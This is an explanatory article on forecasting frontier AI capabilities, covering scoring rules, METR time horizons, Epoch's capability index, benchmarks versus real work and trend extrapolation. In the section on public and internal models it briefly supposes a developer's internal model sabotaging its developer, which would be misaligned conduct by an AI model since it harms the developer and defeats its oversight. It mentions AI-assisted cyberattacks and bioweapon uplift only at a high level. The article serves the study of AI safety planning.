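# Forecasting the capabilities of frontier AI models, and how far to trust developers' own predictions

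## What a capability forecast is and why safety measures depend on it

A capability forecast is a prediction of what an AI system will be able to do, made before anyone can test it. Most such forecasts concern frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached at a given time. The handful of companies that train these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called developers. Some of the abilities being forecast are dangerous if misused, such as breaking into computer networks or advising on biological weapons. Anyone who wants protections in place by the time a model has such an ability has to estimate when that will be. Developers make these estimates with knowledge of their own unpublished models and plans, which outside forecasters (academics, research groups, and people with a good record in prediction tournaments) lack.

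### How developers make and test a frontier model

Developers train a model in stages. The model is a neural network, a large web of simple computing units joined by adjustable connections. In pretraining, the developer feeds it an enormous quantity of text and other data and has it predict what comes next. When a prediction is wrong, the training process slightly corrects the strengths of the connections, called the model's "weights". According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from over 30 countries and international bodies, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The usual measure of its size is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). By 2025 the largest runs had probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

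In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards it for success. For conversation, the reward comes from human ratings. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, so the model can practise on a huge number of problems. The developer then adds a web browser, a memory, a machine on which to run programs, and "scaffolding", the code that connects these tools to the model so that it can work towards a goal over many steps. The model can also use more computing power per answer by writing out intermediate steps first. Bengio and colleagues found that a growing share of recent gains came from these methods, applied after pretraining.

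A model's abilities are harder to forecast because they are not settled when pretraining ends. The same weights can do more with a better browser or ten times the computing power per answer, but a forecast about "the next model" leaves the set-up unspecified.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of graduate-level science questions, and FrontierMath consists of hard mathematics problems. Forecasters like benchmarks because there is little room for argument about whether a predicted score was right. But a high score doesn't guarantee the practical ability people care about. Bengio and colleagues point out that a model that scores 90% on a programming benchmark may still be unable to build a working application.

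### Three questions that people confuse

A capability forecast can predict what the model now in training will be able to do, when an ability will first exist in any model, or when that ability will change the world outside the laboratory. People often support one of these predictions with evidence that bears on another.

A forecast about a model in training covers a specific system over a period of months. The developer knows how much compute has gone into the model and has seen early test results, while outsiders have to infer both.

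A forecast of when an ability will first exist doesn't specify the developer or the method, and it may look decades ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* covers one such question, when AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize). The best-known early collection of these forecasts is in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), who surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016. They asked, among other things, when each of 32 milestones would become feasible, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller.

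AI's effects on the world depend on prices, regulation and habit as well as on the models. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collected forecasts from 339 experts. The median expert expected that by 2030 AI would use 7% of US electricity, assist in 18% of US work hours and give 15% of adults daily companionship. The delay between a capability and its effects varies a great deal. According to Bengio and colleagues, coding assistants spread widely among programmers within one to four years of release, whereas medical systems that match doctors' accuracy in research settings often take another three to five years before hospitals use them widely.

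The difference matters for safety because a model can be misused before it is widely adopted. If a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, the danger begins when the first person with ill intent gets access, even if hospitals and banks are slow to adopt it.

Even experts mix up these questions. Grace and colleagues asked most of their respondents when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reproduces the question, which included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." The combined answers gave a 50% chance within 45 years. A smaller group was asked when machines could be built to do any job better and more cheaply. Jobs consist of tasks, so this should come no later, but the corresponding figure was 122 years. The change of wording moved the date by 77 years, perhaps because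 the mention of jobs made people think about employers and unions.

### How forecasters state a prediction and how to score it

"AI will do this by 2030" is a poor forecast because it leaves out how sure the speaker is. A better forecast attaches probabilities to dates or scores. When Grace and colleagues asked about machines doing every task, the respondents' combined forecast was a 10% chance within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45. The 50% point is the median, the date the forecaster thinks is as likely to be too early as too late. An interval gives a range and the probability that the truth lies inside it. The survey's 50% intervals run from the date by which the event has a 25% chance of happening to the date by which it has a 75% chance.

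"Median" is also used for the middle answer in a group, which causes confusion. When Murphy and colleagues report what the median expert predicts, they rank the experts' answers and take the middle one. That figure doesn't show how unsure any single expert was.

Researchers can ask forecasters either for the year by which an event has a given probability of happening, or for the probability that it will happen by a given year. Both methods should produce the same curve, but in the 2016 survey they did not. Nobody knew which was more accurate, so Grace and colleagues averaged the results.

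A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. For example, about 80% of the events they give an 80% chance should occur. Good forecasts need calibration, but they must also separate likely events from less likely ones. If a third of the events of some kind happen, a person who gives each of them a 33% chance is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't show which events are more likely than others.

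The Brier score rewards both virtues. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, write it as (*f* − *o*)<sup>2</sup>, where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. One then averages over all the questions, and lower is better. Suppose a forecaster makes three predictions about a developer's next model:

| Prediction | Probability | Outcome | Squared error |
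|---|---|---|---|
| Scores above 60% on a certain coding benchmark | 0.9 | happens (1) | 0.01 |
| Completes a certain hacking exercise unaided | 0.7 | does not (0) | 0.49 |
| Gets full marks on a certain mathematics test | 0.2 | does not (0) | 0.04 |

The average is 0.54 / 3 = 0.18. This forecaster did somewhat better than answering 50% to everything, which would have scored 0.25. One confident miss accounts for nearly all of the 0.54.

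Squaring the error gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but reports *f*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *f*)<sup>2</sup> + (1 − *p*)*f*<sup>2</sup>, which simplifies to (*f* − *p*)<sup>2</sup> + *p*(1 − *p*). Only the first term depends on the report, and it is smallest when *f* = *p*. Scoring by the unsquared error would reward exaggeration, because a person who believes 70% would expect an error of 0.42 from reporting 70% and only 0.30 from reporting 100%.

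Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in geopolitical tournaments, had an average Brier score of 0.086 on the ForecastBench question set in March 2026, after an adjustment for difficulty. Kučinskas and colleagues find such scores hard to interpret, so they propose a Brier Index, which is one minus the square root of the Brier score, expressed as a percentage. Superforecasters score 70.6% on this index, which is not the share of questions they got right. Constant 50% answers would score 50%, and perfect foresight would score 100%. The index works best for long records, because on a single question it measures only the distance between the forecast and the outcome, which gives forecasters an incentive to exaggerate their confidence.

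The Brier score is weak on rare events, which is a problem for safety. If one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1% chance, another gives it 5%, and it does not happen, their scores are 0.0001 and 0.0025. The scores are nearly the same even though the second forecaster thought the catastrophe five times as likely, so it would take a great many such questions to find out which forecaster was right.

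### Errors of timing, level and kind

A forecaster can name the right ability but get the date wrong, and the 2016 survey contains errors in both directions. Its median date for matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a hard mathematics contest for university students, was around 2050. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. That is a different contest, but the difference does not account for a 25-year gap. The forecast for laundry was too early. The median date for folding it as fast as a shop assistant was early 2022, and four years later Bengio and colleagues still listed household work among the things that AI-driven robots could not usefully do. A single missed median proves little, since half of all medians should turn out too early and half too late, but a miss of decades is harder to excuse.

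An error of level is a wrong forecast of how well a model will do something that everyone expected it to do to some degree. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from GPT-3, a family of OpenAI language models of different sizes. Versions with fewer than 6 billion weights added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-weight version was correct 8% of the time, and the 175-billion-weight version 80%. Someone who had seen only the smaller models could have predicted improvement and still been far off on the score. However, the models' average error at predicting text fell smoothly as size increased. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than the conditions on any given day.

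Forecasters also make errors of kind, where an ability arrives that nobody had predicted. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, illustrates them with a table from Ng (2016), *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now*, a Harvard Business Review article for executives. Ng had founded Google's main deep-learning team and was running AI at the Chinese company Baidu, so this was one of the best-informed views available. Ng wrote that almost all recent progress came from systems that turn an input into a simple response, such as a photograph into a tag or a recording into a transcript. Ng's rule of thumb was that AI could soon automate whatever takes a person less than a second of thought. Erdil notes that the table includes none of the abilities that stood out by 2025, which were question answering, reading comprehension,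 image generation, programming and mathematics.

This is a little unfair to Ng, who was describing the present and allowed that a breakthrough might come. The mistake was to read his table as a forecast for the next ten years. People could already imagine the missing abilities in 2016. In a survey that year, Grace and colleagues asked about simple programming, school essays, factual questions and mathematics. But their survey has a gap that is worse for safety, since none of its 32 milestones concerns breaking into computers or helping someone make a weapon. By 2025, Bengio and colleagues report, criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in real cyberattacks, and several developers were adding safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons.

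Erdil argues that extrapolation works only for tasks that AI can already do a little. For tasks it cannot do at all, Erdil would start from the human brain and ask how much computing and data a task should need and how hard it would be to find a suitable training method. This is a reasonable corrective to lists drawn from current products, but it yields only a rough order in which AI might learn tasks and a very uncertain date for human-level AI (Erdil's own calculations give at least a 10% chance by 2030). A safety team in 2016 could not have used either to tell that it should start worrying about hacking.

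Developers can still be wrong about what kinds of things a model can do after they have built it. A language model accepts any text, so nobody can test every input, and Ganguli and colleagues warn that whole areas of competence can stay unknown until someone happens to ask about them. They give the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, whose players found that the right inputs could get it to discuss any topic. Test results also depend heavily on elicitation, which is the prompts, tools and extra training that testers use to bring out a model's best performance.

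### Why safeguards cannot wait for the measurement

Every safeguard takes time to put in place. A company has to build and test its filters for dangerous requests, or secure its weights against thieves, and a legislature has to draft and pass a law. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best systems improve noticeably from month to month while major legislation takes years. They add that leading developers have stronger models in-house than the public can use, so even a new public test score lags behind the frontier. Someone who waits for a test to show a dangerous ability before starting work must either leave the model unprotected until the safeguard is ready or hold the model back. Acting on a bad forecast also does harm, because engineers spend months guarding against an ability that does not arrive, harmless users run into refusals, and a rule written for the wrong danger can be hard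 to repeal. Bengio and colleagues call this choice between acting early and waiting for evidence the "evidence dilemma".

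## Choosing what to measure

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the research group Epoch AI's overall index of AI capability, two points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On a version of the index that covers only software engineering, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. A prediction that either company would lead would therefore have been right on one index and wrong on the other.

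A single benchmark is easy to score, but models often solve it within a couple of years. As scores approach the maximum, which researchers call saturation, the benchmark no longer distinguishes good models from better ones. A forecast that looks several years ahead needs a scale that stays useful after models have solved the individual benchmarks. Two such scales are widely used. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures time horizons, and Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

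### How METR derives a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person rather than the model. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, which takes a person three seconds, is to pick out the shell script from four file names. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster.

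To measure how long the tasks take humans, METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and timed them. For each task, Kwa and colleagues took the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives one very slow person less weight than an ordinary average would. They estimated the times themselves for 21 tasks that had no human timings. Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and Kwa and colleagues converted every result into a success or failure.

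Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones:

*p* = σ(β(ln *h* − ln *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, and ln is the natural logarithm. The fit gives *h* and β for each model. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. Setting σ(*x*) = 0.8 gives *x* = ln 4, or about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is *h* × e<sup>−1.39/β</sup>. A model with a shallow curve has an 80% horizon far below its 50% horizon.

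GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, makes a good worked example. METR's readings, which tdo (2025) relayed in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points fix β at about 0.81, and the rest of the curve follows. The right-hand column below comes from a simpler model in Ord (2025), *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*

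| Human time for the task | Success on the logistic curve | Success at a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 95% | 98% |
| 25 minutes | 80% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 66% | 74% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 9% |

Ord assumes that an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of human-equivalent work, so its success rate halves with each additional 2 hours 17 minutes. On this model the 80% horizon is always 0.32 (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5) times the 50% horizon, or about a third as long. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons only a sixth to a quarter as long as 50% ones, though Ord's curve fitted their data about as well overall with one free parameter instead of two. The two curves differ most on long tasks, where there is the least data to choose between them.

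The choice of success rate can change the measured time horizon more than a new generation of models does. METR's first published time horizons for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14 hours 30 minutes at a 50% success rate and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. A criminal who can easily retry a break-in may be content with 50% or much less. A company that wants to leave an agent alone with its accounts needs far more than 80%, but METR doesn't report horizons at 99% because that would require many more tasks, nearly all very short.

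A model with a two-hour horizon can always succeed on some two-hour tasks and always fail on others, rather than succeeding half the time on each. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page of results, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks around that length, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

A task's measured length also depends on who is timed. METR timed professionals who were new to each task. When Kwa and colleagues had people fix real problems in METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The models' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict but were lower than the maintainers' times would predict. A task that METR rates at eight hours might therefore take an hour or so for someone who knows the job.

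Equal multiples on the time-horizon scale can represent different amounts of improvement. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

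### How Epoch AI builds its index

Human timings are expensive, and most benchmarks have none. The ECI works out difficulty from the models' own results, using item-response theory, the branch of statistics that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. If a model has capability *C*, and a benchmark has difficulty *D* and slope *a*, then

expected score = σ(*a*(*C* − *D*))

This is the same S-curve as METR's, but with an estimated difficulty in place of the logarithm of human time. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known scores at once. This works even if some models haven't been run on some benchmarks, as long as there is enough overlap. The formula depends only on the difference between *C* and *D*, so the numbers on the scale are arbitrary until someone fixes two of them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which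 applies the same formula to individual mathematics questions, sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 to match the ECI.

To turn a forecast of the index into something checkable, one puts the predicted *C* into the formula with a benchmark's fitted *D* and *a*. Suppose that an easier benchmark has a difficulty of 150, a harder one has 175, and both have a slope of 0.1 (invented figures, for illustration):

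| Index value | Expected score, easier benchmark | Expected score, harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50% | 8% |
| 160 | 73% | 18% |
| 170 | 88% | 38% |
| 180 | 95% | 62% |

The step from 170 to 180 adds 7 percentage points on the easier benchmark and 24 on the harder one. A forecaster who followed only the easier benchmark would think progress was petering out.

These are expected scores for a typical model at that level, but actual models are stronger in some areas than in others. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on Epoch's mathematics index and 166 overall, so a forecaster using the overall figure would have expected too little of it in mathematics and slightly too much in programming.

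The index also has no natural meaning. Nguyen and Fithian describe this as the downside of combining many benchmarks, whereas METR's hours are easier to interpret but come from one kind of task. A security team told to expect "180 by next summer" still wouldn't know what a model at 180 can break into. *BRIDGE* (2026) partly addresses this by predicting human times from model performance. It fits an item-response model to several benchmarks together, uses METR's tasks to learn how difficulty relates to human time, and then estimates times for other benchmarks. However, a relation found in METR's mostly software tasks may not hold elsewhere.

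### What happens near the top of a scale

By early 2026, METR had few tasks left that were too hard for the best models. After correcting an error in its calculations, METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* why the interval is so wide. Of the 19 software tasks in the suite that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, and four reliably. Estimating the 50% point precisely requires plenty of tasks on both sides of it, and the suite had almost none on the harder side. METR could therefore rule out a horizon of two hours but could hardly distinguish 20 hours from 60.

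The human completion times for the remaining long tasks were also uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the January revision of the suite, increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31. The revision raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 minutes to 214 and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, mainly because the tasks had changed. A forecast in hours that doesn't name the version of the test can therefore come true or fail because the tester replaced some tasks. METR now warns on its results page that measurements above 16 hours on this suite are unreliable.

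Trends are more robust than levels. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) treated the human times as uncertain and recalculated METR's results. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28% to 47%. Yet the estimated growth rate changed by less than 10% in every version. An unusually easy set of tasks raises all the models' scores together, so it affects comparisons between models much less than the scores themselves.

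Cotra questions whether time horizons are a useful measure for very long tasks. Fixing one stubborn bug requires keeping the whole problem in mind, but a project that takes months usually divides into pieces that different people can do. METR already doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. If most large software projects are bundles of week-long ones, an agent that could do any 80-hour task might make progress on projects of any size, and a forecast of a "one-year horizon" would mean little. Cotra thinks splitting projects up this way probably won't fully work, because dividing them cleanly is hard.

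METR responded by adding much longer tasks and some open-ended ones to its suite (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, November 2026). On the expanded suite, GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information. The human times for the longest added tasks are again estimates, so the one-week figure is less certain than GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes.

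Models looked weaker on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its own researchers judged none of the tests useful, as Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They did improve at designing tests. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below" it, though the bar must be lower than real usefulness. But a forecaster can't do much with a change in these ratings, because it has no unit and depends on who is judging. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

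### Benchmark results beside real work

Developers can train models on tasks that a program can grade, and testers prefer the same tasks because they are easy to score. This makes benchmarks a biased sample of work. METR (2025) measured the bias on a small scale by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet real problems from open-source software projects. The agent passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's contributions by hand and found that none was fit to merge without changes.

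Later models have not closed the gap. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave models work that Epoch AI's staff do, including graphic design and planning research projects, and marked it by the standards Epoch applies to people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, averaging 65% of the marks. The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, and none met the standard for an employee.

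OpenAI has far more data, since its researchers hand work to coding agents all day. OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), put unassisted success at 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (the software that runs a finished model).

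The company had described its method two months earlier, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). An AI classifier judges whether an agent succeeded at work researchers delegated to it. OpenAI sorts the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have needed, and leaves out those whose outcome is uncertain. It also records whether the researcher had to step in, which happened in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The method measures real work with real stakes, which no benchmark does. But the human times are estimates, one AI system is grading another's work, and the excluded tasks may not resemble the rest. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary.

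### Do benchmark horizons overstate real ones a hundredfold?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that such data discredit the best-known charts in AI. Naam compares 80% horizons on work inside OpenAI and Google with the horizons that METR's scale would imply for the same models. The METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as the internal ones at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, Naam reconstructs a METR-style 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. If the two kinds of horizon measure the same thing, anyone planning for agents that can work alone for a day should instead plan for agents that need checking after about ten minutes.

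They do not measure the same thing. The 26.7 hours is Naam's inference from ECI scores, not a METR measurement, and it is well beyond the 16 hours at which METR stopped trusting its old suite. In its November update, METR estimates GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week. If that is a 50% horizon, as METR's headline figures usually are, the usual four- to sixfold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons would put the 80% horizon at roughly 7 to 10 hours. Using that range instead of 26.7 hours would divide the larger ratios by about three or four.

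METR and OpenAI probably also measure human time differently. METR counts the hours a capable person needs when new to the task. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the company's code, the 5- to 18-fold difference that Kwa and colleagues found between contractors' and maintainers' times could account for most of the 33-fold gap.

The 80% mark causes the most trouble because real requests can fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as vague instructions, a missing permission, or an idea that was never going to work. If an agent's success rate halves with every three hours of task length, as in Ord's model, its 80% horizon is 58 minutes. If 15% of all requests are impossible, the same agent's 80% horizon falls to 16 minutes, while its 50% horizon falls only from 3 hours to 2 hours 18 minutes. If 20% were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon. METR removes or repairs broken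 tasks when it finds them, but nobody does this for everyday requests at OpenAI. The 15% is invented, but the resulting curve passes close to both of OpenAI's figures, 46% success at two to four hours and an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes.

Comparing the two scales near 50% avoids much of this problem. OpenAI's 46% suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours, while METR's is about 40 hours, or a working week. METR's figure is therefore roughly 10 to 20 times as long, and differences in how the two scales time humans would explain part of that gap.

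Naam also argues that the real horizon is growing much more slowly than the charts imply, but changes in the mix of tasks make that growth hard to measure. OpenAI's September report found that researchers handed over longer and higher-level tasks as the agents improved. If the tasks within each length band are also getting harder, the measured success rate will understate the improvement. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same questions.

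So the hundredfold figure is not an estimate of how wrong METR is. Naam is still right that many people read METR's hours as hours of a colleague's work, which METR warns against on its own page. Which scale deserves more weight depends on the danger. OpenAI's kind of data is more relevant to whether AI can take over research inside a company, because that work is messy and depends on context. This reasoning applies less to breaking into a computer network, where the attacker usually starts without inside knowledge, success is easy to recognise, and failed attempts may do the attacker little harm. A safety team that discounted hacking forecasts by Naam's ratios would probably underestimate the threat.

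### Public models and internal ones

METR publishes a model's horizon only after the model is released to the public. Bengio and colleagues noted that developers keep stronger models in-house, and METR's chart omits these.

A prediction that "AI will pass this test by June" can refer to public models or to companies' internal ones. A prediction about public models depends on what companies choose to release as well as on what they can build, so it can fail because a company became more cautious. Predictions about internal models depend only on ability, but outsiders have trouble checking them. A trend drawn through public models runs a few months behind the internal trend, provided the delay between building a model and releasing it stays constant. If companies start to hold their best models back for longer, the public trend will flatten while the internal one continues, and outsiders will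 conclude that progress has slowed.

The public version of a model matters for filters on dangerous requests, because customers can misuse only the version they can access. The internal version matters for the risks that the model's weights are stolen, that it sabotages its developer, or that it speeds up AI research. Safeguards against these risks may be needed before the public release. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI confined work on its Astra model to more secure research environments after preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities.

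Giving outside reviewers access to confidential evidence may not let readers check their conclusions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR see confidential evidence, then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take them largely on trust. A forecast about internal models therefore needs to name the test, the success rate, the date, and a tester who will see the model and be allowed to publish the score.

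## Extrapolating from past models

The simplest way to forecast the next model is to plot past models' scores against their release dates and extend the line. This needs no inside knowledge and often works well over a few months. But the forecaster has to choose which models to include, what scale to plot them on, what curve to fit and how much error to allow for. These choices can greatly change the forecast. For example, starting from the same point in late 2025, METR's estimates of the growth rate give time horizons for the end of 2026 that differ more than sixfold.

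### Choosing the points and the scale

Safety planners care about the best model available, so forecasters usually include only models that scored higher than every earlier release. Epoch AI does this by default. The rule slightly favours models whose measured scores are too high by chance, because they are more likely to set a record. It can also make a cluster of releases look like faster progress. Epoch AI therefore repeated the analysis in its April 2026 study of whether progress had sped up, once with only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and once with one value for every day. The conclusions held both times.

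Forecasters should use a scale on which steady progress makes a straight line. Time horizons grow exponentially, so forecasters plot their logarithms. Percentage scores cannot pass 100%, so forecasters usually plot their log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the score as a fraction. Taking the log-odds undoes the S-curve that METR and Epoch AI use to turn ability into a success rate.

| Rise in score | Odds of success | Step in log-odds |
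|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 1:49 to 1:24 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 20% | 1:9 to 1:4 | 0.81 |
| 50% to 60% | 1:1 to 3:2 | 0.41 |
| 80% to 90% | 4:1 to 9:1 | 0.81 |
| 96% to 98% | 24:1 to 49:1 | 0.71 |

A rise from 2% to 4% is about the same step as one from 10% to 20%, since both roughly double the odds. A rise from 50% to 60% is about half as big, even though it adds ten points.

Suppose the best score on a benchmark goes from 10% to 20% in six months. Extending the percentages in a straight line gives 30%, 40% and 50% at the next three half-yearly marks. Extending the log-odds in the same way gives 36%, 56% and 74%, followed by 86% and 94% as the curve flattens. A forecaster who used plain percentages would expect the benchmark to last much longer than it probably will.

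Guessing and faulty questions complicate extrapolation from benchmark scores. On a test with four options per question, a model that knows nothing scores 25% on average. If some answers are marked wrongly, the highest achievable score is below 100%. Epoch AI corrects for both on one of its measures by subtracting the guessing rate from the score and dividing by the difference between the highest achievable score and the guessing rate. On the four-option test, a raw score of 40% becomes 20% if the highest achievable score is 100%. No correction helps with a score of zero, which has no finite log-odds, so a benchmark that no model has begun to solve provides no trend to extrapolate.

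ECI scores don't have to be converted, because they are already in log-odds units. A linear trend in the index implies a linear trend in log-odds on each of its benchmarks.

### Fitting a line and testing it

Most forecasters fit a line to past results by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors. They then backtest the method by fitting a line to only the earlier results and checking its predictions against the later ones.

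The scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026 make a good exercise. The first reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, came out in September 2024. By August 2025 six of them had set records on the index, from OpenAI's o1-mini to GPT-5. The least-squares line through those six rises by 14.0 points a year. Continuing it gives these predictions for the next seven record-setters:

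| Model | Release | Line extended from August 2025 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 152.6 | 150.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.2 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 157.3 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.4 | 158.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 160.2 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.0 | 162.5 |

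The average miss is one point, which is less than a month of progress at that rate. This is remarkably good for a line through six points, but partly luck. Without o1-mini, the slope falls from 14.0 to 11.4 points a year, and the prediction for June 2026 is three points too low. The exercise also uses scores from September 2026, which differ slightly from those a forecaster would have had in August 2025.

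A forecast should come with an interval. Epoch AI fits its own line to all thirteen record-setting reasoning models and also finds a rise of 14 points a year. To get the interval, its analysts refitted the line to 500 randomly resampled versions of the index, then added the usual scatter of models around the line. For 12 November 2026, the central projection was 168.0, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174.1. The interval allows for an uncertain slope and for unusually good or bad models, but not for a change in the trend itself.

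### Has progress sped up?

The trend changed in 2024. In December 2025, Epoch AI found that its index had risen by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after that. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. The September 2026 analysis, which separates models by type instead of by date, found a rise of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models.

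The April 2026 study by Epoch AI is the most careful test of the acceleration. It used four measures:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, including FrontierMath
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools

For each measure, the researchers fitted eight curves, listed here from slowest implied growth to fastest. In the formulas, *y* is the measure, *t* is time, and the other letters are fitted constants.

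| Curve | Formula | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | *a* + *bt* | Constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Reasoning models have their own level and rate |
| Piecewise line | A line with at most one break | The data decide whether and when the trend changed |
| Log-augmented line | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | The rate rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*<sup>2</sup> | The rate rises steadily |
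| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>*p*</sup> | The rate rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | *a* + *b*e<sup>*ct*</sup> | The rate grows by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b* / (*t*<sub>0</sub> − *t*) | Growth becomes infinite at a finite date |

They compared the curves with expanding-window tests. They fitted each curve to the earliest four or five data points and measured its errors on later models, then added one point at a time and repeated the test until the data ran out. They had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly on errors over the following six months.

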